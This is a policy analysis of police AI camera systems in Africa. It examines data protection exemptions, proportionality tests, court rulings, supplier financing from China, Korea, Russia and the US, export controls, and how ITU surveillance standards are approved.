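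The GDPR doesn't apply when the police investigate crime. A separate EU directive from the same year covers that work and lets the police use biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. African legislators mostly borrowed from the GDPR but not from the directive. Their police are therefore either covered by a general data protection act written largely for companies and ordinary agencies, or exempt from it.

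Ghana's *Data Protection Act, 2012* is older than the GDPR and has one of the broadest exemptions. Section 60, as reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Appointment of data protection supervisors*, exempts processing for the purposes of public order, public safety, public morality, national security or "public interest". The processing only has to serve one of these purposes, and nobody has to show that it is necessary. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as "prima facie evidence of exemption", which a court accepts unless somebody disproves it. The certificate may describe the data in general terms, and the section doesn't require the minister to publish it.

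A person "directly affected" by a certificate may ask the High Court to review it, but she would have to know that the certificate exists and covers her. If the minister never signs one, the exemption still applies and there is no certificate to challenge. She could still sue under Article 18(2) of the constitution, whose conditions the section preserves, and argue that the filming is not necessary.

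Ghana seems to have adapted this section from Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998. Under that act too, a minister could sign a certificate that described the data in general terms, and anyone directly affected could challenge it. But the British section covered only national security. Ghana's legislators added the other four purposes, and a Chinese-built system now benefits from the wider exemption.

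Other acts attach more conditions:

| Country | What the exemption covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | The whole act, for five broad purposes | None in the section itself |
| Kenya | The whole act, for national security or public interest | The processing must be necessary |
| South Africa | The whole act, for public bodies working on national security or crime | Other legislation must already contain adequate safeguards |
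| Malawi | People's rights over their data, for purposes including national security and criminal prosecution | Other duties, such as impact assessments, seem to remain |

Under South Africa's condition, the lack of a police camera law brings the police back under the general act, whereas a missing law usually leaves them exempt, as in Ghana. This supports the Information Regulator's position that the act already forbids facial recognition on police body cameras by default. The police have a counter-argument in section 33, which lifts the act's ban on biometric data for bodies that apply criminal law. Even then, they would have to meet the act's general conditions, including having a specific purpose and using no more data than that purpose requires.

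### Accra's cameras and the proportionality test

Human rights lawyers use a test, usually shortened to "legality, necessity and proportionality", to decide whether a restriction on privacy is acceptable. Mutuma breaks it into five questions:

1. Does the measure have a basis in national law?
2. Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
3. Is it suitable for achieving that aim?
4. Is it the least restrictive measure that would work?
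5. Is the harm to people excessive compared with the benefit?

Accra is a good place to test whether African law binds the police who run these systems. The Institute of Development Studies describes cameras running Huawei's facial recognition software in Accra, Ghana's regional capitals, ports of entry and other state sites.

The network in its present form would probably fail on the first question alone. An exemption from the data protection act removes restrictions on the police but doesn't give them a power to scan faces, so the government would have to rely on the police's general duty to prevent crime. Mutuma notes that surveillance rules should be public and detailed enough for people to know how to act. Ghana appears to have published no rules on who can be put on the watch-list or how long the police keep footage.

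Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its trials of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the force had used it unlawfully, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. English rulings don't bind Ghanaian judges, but both countries have common-law systems, and the Welsh force had published far more about its trials than Ghana has about Alpha.

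The aim is easy to establish because Article 18(2) names public safety and the prevention of crime. Suitability is also fairly easy to establish, since the government must show that the cameras can help, and a recording of a robbery plainly can. This would be harder to show for live face matching, which needs good pictures of people who aren't looking at the camera.

Necessity would be harder for Ghana to show. Officers could be limited to searching recordings after a crime, or with a judge's order. They could also run live recognition at a few places for a few hours, as the London police do. Ghana would have to explain why none of these alternatives would be enough, and it can't do that convincingly unless it has measured what the present system achieves.

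The last question depends on the watch-list more than on the software. In the invented city used earlier, a list of 10,000 names produced 500 false alerts and 40 correct ones a day. Suppose the police cut the list to the 1,000 people suspected of the worst crimes, and that a tenth as many of them walk past the cameras:

| Watch-list | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | False alerts for each correct one |
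|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 names | 500 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 names | 50 | 4 | 12.5 |

With the shorter list, the police wrongly flag 450 fewer people a day, and a correct alert leads to a suspected killer instead of, perhaps, somebody with an unpaid fine. Alerts are no more reliable and the software is the same, but a judge could reasonably accept the short list and reject the long one.

Roberts and Wakabi object to more than false alerts. Roberts told IPS that digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, but that thousands of smart cameras watching people suspected of no crime violate human rights. On the invented day, 499,950 of the 500,000 faces belong to people suspected of no crime. Wakabi objects in particular to recording, analysing and retaining faces without consent.

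Consent can't be the deciding factor, because no street camera could operate if everyone in view had to agree. The Bridges case suggests that retention matters more. The court found the Welsh trials proportionate, though unlawful on other grounds. The software discarded the face data of people it didn't match, and the police kept the ordinary video for 31 days. If Accra's police can search a year of stored faces, the harm to the 499,950 is much greater. A network with a short list, a published retention limit and a judge's approval for searches might pass the test, but Wakabi is probably right about networks that have none of these.

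Mutuma considers the standard too demanding in practice and notes that even democracies with strong oversight regularly fall short of it. The article still concludes that the benefits of AI surveillance outweigh the drawbacks if states deal with the concerns, but it also finds African states unprepared to do so.

### What regulators and courts have done

No African data protection authority appears to have fined or shut down a safe-city system, or to have published an inspection of one. Morocco's regulator imposed a moratorium on facial recognition, which has lapsed, and South Africa's regulator objected to a tender for body cameras. In Mauritius, the public auditor tried to examine the camera contracts but saw only extracts.

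Wakabi concludes that none of the 11 countries in the IDS study has an adequate legal framework, and the study also identifies specific failings. According to CMS, none of the governments carried out a human rights risk assessment before its project, and ADF Magazine quotes the finding that citizens in all 11 countries lack adequate means of redress for errors or abuse. Wakabi's broad verdict puts Mauritius, whose Supreme Court stopped the state from storing fingerprints centrally, in the same class as Zimbabwe. The specific failings are easier to check and harder for a government to dispute.

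Courts have been more active than regulators, though mostly on related matters. The longest case concerns the Nigerian police network that ZTE built with an Eximbank loan. In 2014 the Federal High Court ordered a corruption inquiry. The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, a Nigerian campaign group, later went to court over the money, and in May 2023 the court ordered the government to disclose what it had paid to Chinese and local companies. The judges applied anti-corruption and freedom of information law, and nobody seems to have asked them whether the police could lawfully film the streets of Abuja. A ruling on that would have had little practical effect by then, since AidData cites a news agency report that motorists had destroyed or removed nearly all the camera equipment in accidents.

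Kenya's High Court has ruled on a related system, a new identity scheme for which the government had collected fingerprints and facial photographs from almost 40 million people. The court found that the scheme lacked sufficient safeguards, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*. In October 2021 it quashed the rollout of the identity cards because officials had not first done the data protection impact assessment that the 2019 act requires. It applied the act even though officials had gathered the data before the act existed. A Kenyan could use the same argument against Nairobi's cameras, which also predate the act, although the government would reply that the cameras are exempt because national security requires them.

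In February 2021, in a case that the investigative newsroom amaBhungane had started, South Africa's Constitutional Court declared the state's bulk interception of communications unlawful because no law authorised it. The judges didn't need to decide whether the interception was useful or excessive. Most African camera networks would be vulnerable to the same reasoning.

### AI strategies

Governments have written AI strategies faster than they have passed laws on police cameras. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union as of mid-2026, and rated how prominent ethics, governance and risk are in each document. They rated speeches and press statements separately.

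| | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |

Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's covers data colonialism and the power of platforms. But none of these ratings measures what the police may do. The safety passages mostly concern disinformation, data privacy, bias, cyber security and jobs, although Iluobe and Selvan list the misuse of surveillance among the risks already present in Africa. Their rating for institutional detail is less useful because 13 of the 14 documents get the same mark.

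A strategy also creates no right that a citizen can enforce in court. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is a plan for member states, not a treaty like the Malabo Convention. When *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compared national approaches, South Africa had only a draft AI policy, and the paper listed the country's data protection act as its regulation for AI. That act matters far more for the police than the draft policy does.

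### Whether new laws would legitimise the cameras

The IDS researchers want parliaments to pass laws specifically on the surveillance of public space. According to Biometric Update, such laws should define permitted uses, limit how long technology providers keep data and require a judge's approval for certain kinds of monitoring. Jili thinks this could be dangerous because, as CMS summarises the objection, governments often legitimise surveillance through laws that criminalise ordinary citizens. On this view, the difficulty is how a society balances security and liberty once the technology is embedded in its institutions.

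South Africa illustrates the danger. The amaBhungane challenge to bulk interception succeeded because no law authorised it. Parliament then passed a law, signed by President Cyril Ramaphosa in March 2025, that allows bulk interception with a judge's approval. That requirement is an improvement, but nobody can now win a challenge on the ground that no law exists. Mutuma counts at least 13 African states with laws that let the government carry out electronic surveillance and intercept private conversations, and treats these laws as a sign of commitment to rights. Jili's argument suggests a less favourable reading of them.

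A proposed Zambian law seems to fit that argument too. Officials discussed a CCTV Public Protection Bill in March 2026, according to a blog post, *LCC ATTENDS CCTV PUBLIC PROTECTION BILL MEETING* (2026). The committee's chairman, retired general Morgan Sitwala, said the bill would strengthen the security agencies, require the public to register their cameras, protect citizens' rights, and punish people who use CCTV to invade others' privacy. The post is weak evidence of the bill's contents, but the duties it describes fall on camera owners, and it mentions no limit on the police.

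Wakabi's proposals partly answer Jili, because a law that restricts facial recognition or requires an assessment first can prevent a purchase as well as authorise one. The absence of a law also helps only people who can take the state to an independent court. Uganda's police used cameras to find protesters in 2020 without waiting for a statute, and the Kenyans who stopped the identity cards won because a statute existed.

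Jili's objection is therefore a better reason to read each bill closely than to do without one. A simple check is whether the bill would outlaw anything the police now do. If it wouldn't, it will mainly give existing practice a legal basis.

SAIIA's *The City Surveillance State*, on Johannesburg, takes a third position and recommends hard bans in South Africa on state and corporate CCTV surveillance and on surveillance centres. A ban would not legitimise the cameras, but it would remove ordinary recordings that help to solve robberies, and the same courts and regulators would have to enforce it. An earlier IDS study by Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues (2021), *Surveillance Law in Africa*, had a narrower aim. It drew nine principles from existing guidelines to target surveillance on the most serious crimes.

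### Blantyre, before anyone has bought anything

Malawi is now deciding whether to build a system of this kind. *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 28 September 2026 that the regulator, MACRA, had recommended AI cameras across Blantyre, the commercial capital, after meeting the city assembly. MACRA's director general, Mayamiko Nkoloma, had also described a pilot to a parliamentary committee, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi advances cybersecurity, smart city plans*. The pilot would start at two roundabouts, a pedestrian crossing and Limbe Market, with intelligent cameras, number-plate readers and a command centre.

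Facial recognition isn't on that list, but it could be added later without much new equipment. The Limbe police already have their own cameras, some of which a bank paid for. Mlanjira reports in *Limbe Police’s CCTV security surveillance project to include drones* that the police plan to connect their system to the National Registration Bureau to detect wanted suspects. If MACRA's cameras at the market fed the police station, the pilot could search for faces as well as number plates.

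The rules that Malawi already has apply at different moments:

| Step | When it is due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tender under procurement law | Before purchase | Procurement authority |
| Vote in Parliament, if a foreign loan pays | Before borrowing | MPs |
| Impact assessment for high-risk processing | Before processing starts | MACRA |
| A law that justifies restricting privacy | Before the restriction | Courts, if somebody sues |

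The impact assessment is the step most likely to expose a bad plan, but Malawi's data protection act does not require it before the purchase. ITLawCo's *Malawi's Data Protection Act 2024* explains that an organisation must submit the assessment before processing begins. MACRA could therefore sign a contract, install the cameras and write the assessment in the week before switching them on. By then it would have spent the money, and the assessor would be under pressure to find the risks acceptable.

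The act makes MACRA the data protection regulator (Global Network Initiative, 2025), so it would receive the assessment of cameras that it proposes itself. Mutuma wants the body that authorises surveillance to be separate from the one that carries it out, as well as expert, properly funded and competent to judge legality. MACRA may well have the expertise, but it lacks the separation here. It also helped to draft the act, along with the registration bureau and two ministries, in a World Bank-funded project, according to the government's Public Private Partnership Commission (PPPC).

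The act's exceptions could weaken it further. Tech Hive Advisory's *Malawi's Data Protection Act* lists the grounds on which an organisation may restrict people's rights over their data, including national security, criminal prosecution and a public authority's regulatory functions. As a public authority with regulatory functions, MACRA might claim the last of these. But the exceptions are in the part of the act on individual rights, and the duty to assess impact is in the next part, so that duty should still apply even if MACRA refuses to tell people what the cameras have recorded about them.

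In July 2026, Malawi's detailed regulations for organisations that handle personal data were still proposals (Chiputula, 2026, *MACRA targets stronger data protection compliance*). They include annual registration fees (Nzangaya, 2026, *MACRA plans mandatory data registration fees*). Malawi also has no dedicated AI law, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

MACRA's last surveillance purchase is not encouraging. In January 2025, less than eight months before a general election, technicians from the Ghanaian company Hashcom installed a $1.5 million system for monitoring Facebook, X and LinkedIn. MACRA had awarded the contract only 15 days earlier, according to allAfrica's *Questions Grow Over Malawi's Social Media Monitoring System Amid Oversight Concerns* (2026), which left very little time for a serious impact assessment unless MACRA had prepared one before the award. The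 supplier wasn't Chinese and the article mentions no Chinese loan, so Chinese involvement can't explain the haste.

Malawi's MPs heard about Blantyre while it was still a proposal, an advantage Ghana's MPs lacked when they voted on Alpha's loan eleven months after the ministry had signed the contract. The committee could ask MACRA to publish the impact assessment before signing anything, and ask another body to review it.

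## Whether suppliers from other countries attach different rules

MACRA does not have to buy Blantyre's cameras from a Chinese company. Malawi was the only one of five countries to reject the safe-city packages that Chinese companies offered, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). CMS lists companies from South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, France and the United States as competitors of Chinese companies. If Chinese suppliers attach Chinese rules to their camera systems, a government that buys elsewhere should get different rules.

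### A Korean loan for Lusaka

In January 2016 Zambia's cabinet approved a $41.5 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of Korea for a "Public Safety and Information System" in Lusaka. The Lusaka Times (2016) published the cabinet's statement, which gives the terms. They were far softer than the ones China Eximbank gave Ghana three years later:

| | Korea to Zambia, 2016 | China to Ghana, 2019 |
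|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Length, with grace period | 25 years, 15 of grace | 20 years, 5 of grace |
| Interest per $100 borrowed | About $0.20 | $32.50 |
| Grant element at a 10% reference rate | 85% | 51% |
| Grant element at a 5% reference rate | 63% | 23% |

The Korean figures assume that the 25 years include the grace period. Over the whole loan, Zambia would pay about $85,000 in interest, plus a 0.1% service charge.

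Even so, Zambia borrowed $178.5 million from China Development Bank for its Safe City Project that October, more than four times the Korean amount, on terms that AidData lists as unknown. Cheap credit alone therefore can't explain why Chinese companies lead this market. The size of the loan, or ZTE's existing relationship with the ministry, may have mattered more. It is unclear whether Zambia ever drew the Korean money, so nobody can compare how the police would have used the two systems.

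The cabinet announced no conditions on footage or policing. Seven months before a general election, its spokesman, Chishimba Kambwili, justified the loan by citing rising crime and "the disorderly conduct of some sections of our society", a phrase that could cover opposition rallies as well as bar fights.

One detail suggests that Zambia brought its own rules. Malakata (2016), in *Zambia secures US$41.5-million loan for CCTV initiative*, reported that the system could link driving licences to bank accounts to collect fines, as the ministry had wanted from ZTE in 2013. If the ministry took this plan from a Chinese vendor to a Korean lender, the plan was Zambian. But Malakata also reported the ZTE plan, and the 2016 article may repeat background from that earlier report.

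### Uganda's Russian number plates

Uganda is a better test because it bought from two countries. Two years after it ordered Huawei's cameras, the government announced an agreement with Russia's Joint Stock Company Global Security for an Intelligent Transport Monitoring System, which puts trackable digital plates on cars and motorcycles. President Museveni had wanted electronic plates so that police could trace the owners of vehicles found at crime scenes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023).

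The Daily Monitor's *Firm behind Uganda digital car plates linked to Russian military* reports that the company got the contract without an open tender, and that it invests its own money and recovers it from traffic fines. Unlike with a Chinese loan, Uganda doesn't borrow, and drivers pay for the system through their fines. The cost was $123 million in the company's feasibility study but $257 million in the government's financial model. If fines were the only income over the ten-year deal, they would have to bring in about $12 million a year to cover the first figure or $26 million to cover the second, before running costs or profit.

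Ghana owes China Eximbank the same interest however many people the police stop. But a company paid from fines earns more when the system catches more drivers, so it has a financial stake in where the cameras stand and how strictly the police enforce small offences. Of the deals compared here, the one funded by fines gives the supplier the most direct stake in how the police work.

The Russian company helps operate Uganda's system for the first ten years and only then hands it over. Huawei, by contrast, says it doesn't run its customers' systems. Ugandans who worry about foreigners seeing police data have more reason to worry about the Russian contract, because operating the system gives the company access to that data.

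Parliament examined the deal in October 2026, five years after the announcement. Mwine Mpaka, who chairs the committee on physical infrastructure, asked how the price had grown and "Who determined the user requirements" (allAfrica, *Parliament Questions Legality of Digital Number Plate Deal Over $134m Cost Discrepancy*, 2026). The company brought its agreement to a closed meeting to show that the deal was lawful (Ochwo, *Russian firm JSC tables agreement for digital number plates*, 2026). The MPs then asked the Auditor General to audit the company and promised to hand over the agreement (Parliament of Uganda, *Audit Russian digital number plate firm*). Auditors in Mauritius never got that much information about their country's Huawei system.

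At the end of the month Museveni summoned the company's owners. Unnamed sources told the *Nile Post* that the digital plates had not been part of the original agreement, according to allAfrica's *Museveni Orders Itms Contractor to Explain Cost Increase, Tracking Gaps* (2026). The reported questions concern the price, the procurement and whether the plates work, but not what the police may do with a record of every journey.

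### Honeywell in Egypt, and smaller sellers

The clearest American case is in Egypt, where Honeywell signed contracts in February 2019 for the security system of the new administrative capital, with more than 6,000 cameras and a single command centre. The price was $31 million, according to Enterprise's *Honeywell signs agreement with Egypt to develop NAC security system* (2019). In its announcement, Zawya's *Honeywell to deploy world class public safety and security infrastructure*, the company promised "sophisticated video analytics to monitor crowds". Chinese companies are therefore not the only ones that offer crowd monitoring to authoritarian governments.

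Honeywell's price comes to about $5,200 per camera, compared with $28,000 in Ghana. This gap is little evidence of who is cheaper, because Ghana's price covers far more than cameras. Judging by Honeywell's number, some or all of the 6,000 cameras that the 2026 IDS study counts in Egypt may be American, although the study's subtitle describes it as a map of Chinese AI surveillance.

German and Israeli companies have mostly sold products other than safe-city systems. In 2023, the Institute of Development Studies named Germany, Italy and Israel as the main exporters of software for hacking phones. Their products are still used alongside the cameras, such as the identity register that Mühlbauer helped to build in Uganda and the Israeli software in South African neighbourhoods. A Dubai business group is involved in Zimbabwe's Zim Cyber City. More sales may exist, since the Institute of Development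 Studies' *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023) relied on open sources and did not try to list every contract.

| | Huawei and CMEC, Ghana | Korean loan, Zambia | Global Security, Uganda | Honeywell, Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $234.6 million | $41.5 million (loan) | $123 million or $257 million | $31 million |
| Finance | Eximbank loan for 85% | Nearly interest-free loan | Company recovers its costs from fines | No loan reported |
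| Who runs it | Ghanaian security agencies | Home affairs ministry | Company and government, for ten years | Not reported |
| Known conditions on police use | None | None | None | None |

The evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks, because only Ghana's loan agreement is public. But a supplier or lender that had negotiated limits on how police use a system would have good reason to publicize them.

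### What exporting states ask of their sellers

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses. Companies need a licence for listed items, including equipment for intercepting phone communications and monitoring internet traffic. Under Article 5, they may also need one for an unlisted surveillance product if a national authority tells them that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A company that discovers such a purpose in its own checks must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

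Street cameras mostly fall outside this rule because it covers only products specially designed for "covert surveillance", and a camera on a pole is in plain view. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, software for searching faces in stored video could be covered, depending on its design. So a German company might need a licence to sell Uganda that software, but almost certainly would not need one to sell it the cameras.

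The EU's AI Act is stricter about live facial recognition, but only for use inside the EU. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using the technology in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the act to cover European companies that sell banned systems abroad, but the final text left this out. A French company may therefore sell Dakar a system that police in Lyon could not lawfully use in the same way.

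American restrictions mostly concern Chinese companies. A 2018 defence act bars federal agencies from buying Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua equipment or funding its purchase through grants or loans. In 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, and later Hikvision and Dahua, to its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to them. It cited repression in Xinjiang as a reason for listing the two camera makers. An African ministry may still buy from all four companies, unless it pays with American aid.

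The restrictions seem to have had little effect on African sales. Seven years later, Chinese companies supplied every country in the IDS study, and Guinea signed for its Huawei system in March 2026. The restrictions may have raised Huawei's costs by cutting it off from advanced chips, though cameras and police radios don't need the best ones. They may also have pushed the companies to try harder to sell in places like Africa, but nobody has measured either effect.

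The US government has paid less attention to its own companies' sales of surveillance equipment. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences for facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the rule. Its latest export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese companies' reach. It adds a licence requirement for five countries, none of them African, where buyers might pass chips on.

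China also regulates exports, through its Export Control Law of 2020 and a separate catalogue that restricts the export of some AI techniques. The law protects national security and interests, and neither measure is designed to protect protesters abroad. Within China, the law allows face-recognition cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and operators must put up signs. Rules in force since June 2025 add further duties, but only for processing faces inside China. When a Chinese company sells a system to Kampala, China's domestic rules on use do not apply there, just as European domestic rules do not apply to systems sold by European companies.

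### The American package

The United States has begun a programme that openly aims to export norms. On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, and the Commerce Department launched the programme that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, said it wanted global AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". Chinese officials, by contrast, say they do not export a model for other countries to follow.

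The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies to offer hardware, data, AI models, cyber security and applications together. American content should make up 51% of the hardware's value, and American owners should normally control the models. The group may not include members, subcontractors or local partners from a "country of concern", a category that includes China. It must also describe its privacy measures and follow American cyber security standards or comparable ones.

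None of the conditions covers how people filmed by the cameras are treated. The department weighs the national interest, cyber security and the risk posed by particular users, and that last test could in principle stop a sale to an abusive police force. But a group doesn't have to name a buyer when it applies, so officials can approve a package before anyone knows which police force might want it or can judge how it would be used.

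The ban on Chinese-owned local partners may be more restrictive in Africa than the content rules, because Huawei has built so much of the continent's telecoms network. A package could still run over that network, but a Chinese-owned contractor couldn't install or maintain the package. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the main hardware or AI models for a package in its own country, so a Kenyan AI company could in principle supply the models for Kenya.

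Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the window closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department chose the first 33. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". One of the 33 packages is Salesforce's, which runs on the company's own cloud (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November companies could also apply for single deals without offering all five layers, which would suit a police camera contract better.

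The US Export-Import Bank could help finance American AI exports. It is allowed to have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding and has used about $34 billion of that, according to TNW's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. A loan from that pool for a mostly American package would look a lot like the tied loans that American officials criticise China for making.

No African government appears to have bought a U.S. AI export package by early December 2026. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal to send tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026), but nothing on that scale has come to Africa. In June, Munga's *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (2026) argued for starting with Kenya. The Institute for Progress'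 *America's AI Exports Program* warned that packages the size of a data centre would shut out many developing countries and leave openings for Chinese competitors. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) cautioned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

### New vendor, same watch-list

A ministry that replaced Huawei with Honeywell would still have to decide whom to put on the watch-list, how high to set the alert threshold and how long to keep the footage. No known contract or exporting country's law settles these questions for an African police force.

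Switching from a Chinese to an American supplier would change which foreign government might get the data. China's intelligence law requires companies to help its intelligence agencies. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order certain American technology companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. The American procedure protects the person concerned better, because it generally requires a judge's warrant for the content of messages or files and lets the company contest the order. Neither supplier would satisfy a ministry in Accra that wants no foreign access.

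A ministry might even lose control by buying American. The Institute for Progress recommends exporting American-operated cloud services to countries that aren't close allies, partly for national security reasons. An American company would run the servers, wherever they were located, and the ministry would be its customer.

Western governments have been stricter about who may buy surveillance systems than about how buyers use them. One country's refusal to sell does not protect people if another country's vendors fill the order, as Chinese companies did in Zimbabwe. Wakabi told CIVICUS that exporting states and donors should put stricter safeguards on both the sale and the financing of these systems.

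Financing is probably the more promising of the two. A bank that lends in instalments, as China Eximbank did in Ghana, can stop lending partway. Korea's or America's bank could hold back the second instalment until the police had published their watch-list rules and a date for deleting footage. A borrower that found those terms too strict could borrow from Beijing instead, but it would give up a loan like Zambia's, at 0.01% interest.

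## Where technical standards and safety tests are made

A bank that wanted the police to disclose their error rate before it released the next instalment would need an agreed way to measure it, and such methods exist. Committees in Geneva write technical standards for surveillance cameras, a US agency runs the best-known tests of facial recognition, and since 2023 governments have set up several bodies to study "AI safety". Officials in Accra or Lusaka can use much of what these bodies produce, but very little of it applies to their police unless those officials adopt it.

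### How ITU approves a standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, has 194 member states, and companies can join its standards branch as "sector members". More than 6,000 of its standards, called Recommendations, are in force. ITU says they become mandatory only when a country adopts them in its national law, though compliance is high because equipment from different makers has to work together.

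A standard starts as a "work item" that members, often companies, propose to one of the agency's study groups. Editors from companies, universities or ministries then write the draft, which can take years. The rules for what happens next are in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023):

1. Once the study group thinks a draft is ready, all members get four weeks to object, with reasons and suggested changes.
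2. If nobody points out anything worse than a spelling mistake, the draft becomes a standard when the four weeks end.
3. If somebody does, experts try to settle the comments, and members get three more weeks to check the new text. The group's chair can also send it straight to the next meeting.
4. If objections remain, the study group decides at a meeting. Members should look for a decision that nobody opposes, but failing that, the draft still passes unless at least two member states in the room oppose it.

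A company can propose a standard, write it and object to it, but in a final disagreement only governments count.

Any member state at the meeting can take a text off the fast track by declaring that it has policy or regulatory implications. The text then moves to the slower "traditional" process in ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), where the member states present must approve it without opposition. Ghana or Zambia could therefore block a surveillance standard on its own, provided it sent someone to the meeting.

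Few countries take part in setting these standards. The July 2026 meeting of the International Telecommunication Union's Study Group 21, which handles video surveillance, had 509 participants from 35 countries, according to ITU (2026). The group's chair, Noah Luo, works for Huawei, and Yuan Zhang of China Telecom and Justin Ridge of Nokia jointly chair the working party responsible for surveillance. Africans also help run the group, and its vice-chairs include Joseph Onaya of Kenya's Communications Authority and Sarra Rebhi of Tunisia's national broadcasting office. The meeting started 63 new work items, and the first dozen on the list all have editors from China, South Korea, Japan or the World Health Organization. African states also have a regional group for Study Group 20, which covers smart cities. The papers for its meeting of 30 March 2026 included the approval rules, according to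 ITU (2026), so the officials who attended could learn how to block a text.

### The facial recognition standard that ITU dropped

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, based on leaked documents, that Chinese companies were shaping UN standards for facial recognition. ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were among those making proposals, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The worry was partly commercial, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), since China has long sought standards that match how its products already work. It was also political, because Chinese companies had developed much of this technology while the state was using it against the Uyghurs.

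The main proposal failed. Members had registered it in November 2017, with Yuan Zhang as one of its two editors. It moved to the traditional process in March 2020, three months after the press reports, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). In April 2021, 19 European states and the European Union proposed ending the work, according to the entry for ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). ITU also lists a separate British proposal to delete it. The study group agreed that month to stop the work. No African government sponsored either proposal. Only ITU members can open the two documents, so the public can see who objected but can't read their reasons.

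Other surveillance standards have had an easier time:

| Subject | Companies and institutes behind it | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in surveillance | None listed | Traditional, from 2020 | Stopped in April 2021 |
| Ultra-high-definition 5G cameras | Huawei, Dahua, China Telecom, China Mobile, a state standards institute | Fast | Approved in December 2022 |
| Vehicle recognition | None listed | Fast | Under study since 2018 |
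| Surveillance by cooperating AI agents | State Grid, China Telecom, Dahua, Zhejiang Lab | Fast | Due in 2027 |
| Surveillance by foundation models | Dahua, China Telecom, China Mobile, Zhejiang University | Traditional | Due in 2028 |

The camera standard in the second row, ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera*, covers use cases, functions and performance. Governments seem less troubled by vehicle recognition than by face recognition. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) shares two of its three editors with the abandoned item on faces, but the study group has given the vehicle item low priority.

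The newest proposals are more ambitious. ITU's *Foundation model-based intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025) covers systems that use a foundation model, a large AI model trained for many purposes, to analyse footage, predict risks and write reports in plain language. ITU's *Requirements and framework of multimodal agents collaboration based video surveillance system* covers AI agents that share the work. According to the summary of the first, such a system "effectively reduces false alarm rates", but buyers cannot check that claim without a figure. A standard would help them more if it set a maximum false alarm rate and a way to measure it than if it only listed functions.

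European governments stopped the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) from endorsing a facial recognition standard written by the industry. This had no visible effect on sales in Africa, where Chinese companies kept selling these systems without an ITU standard.

### How a standard gets into a tender

Developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy, according to the South China Morning Post. A parliament or regulator can do this by writing the standard into law. World trade rules also push governments to base product regulations on international standards, but they exempt the specifications governments write for their own purchases. Standards therefore usually reach police camera systems through the tender or the contract.

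An official in Lusaka who has to write a tender for 500 cameras without an engineer's help might require every bidder to comply with ITU's camera standard. Huawei and Dahua backed that standard and presumably comply already, while a smaller competitor may have to redesign a product or pay for tests. Patents can add to the advantage. ITU asks participants to declare any patent that a standard might require, and the owner can then normally charge reasonable fees. ITU doesn't require Zambia to use the standard, but once the tender does, a choice that Chinese companies made at ITU limits who can bid.

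A standard can also help the buyer. The H.265 video format, for example, makes it easier for Ghana to change camera makers. Suppliers of the Accra system must use the format because it was part of Ghana's order, and ITU has no power to inspect the cameras.

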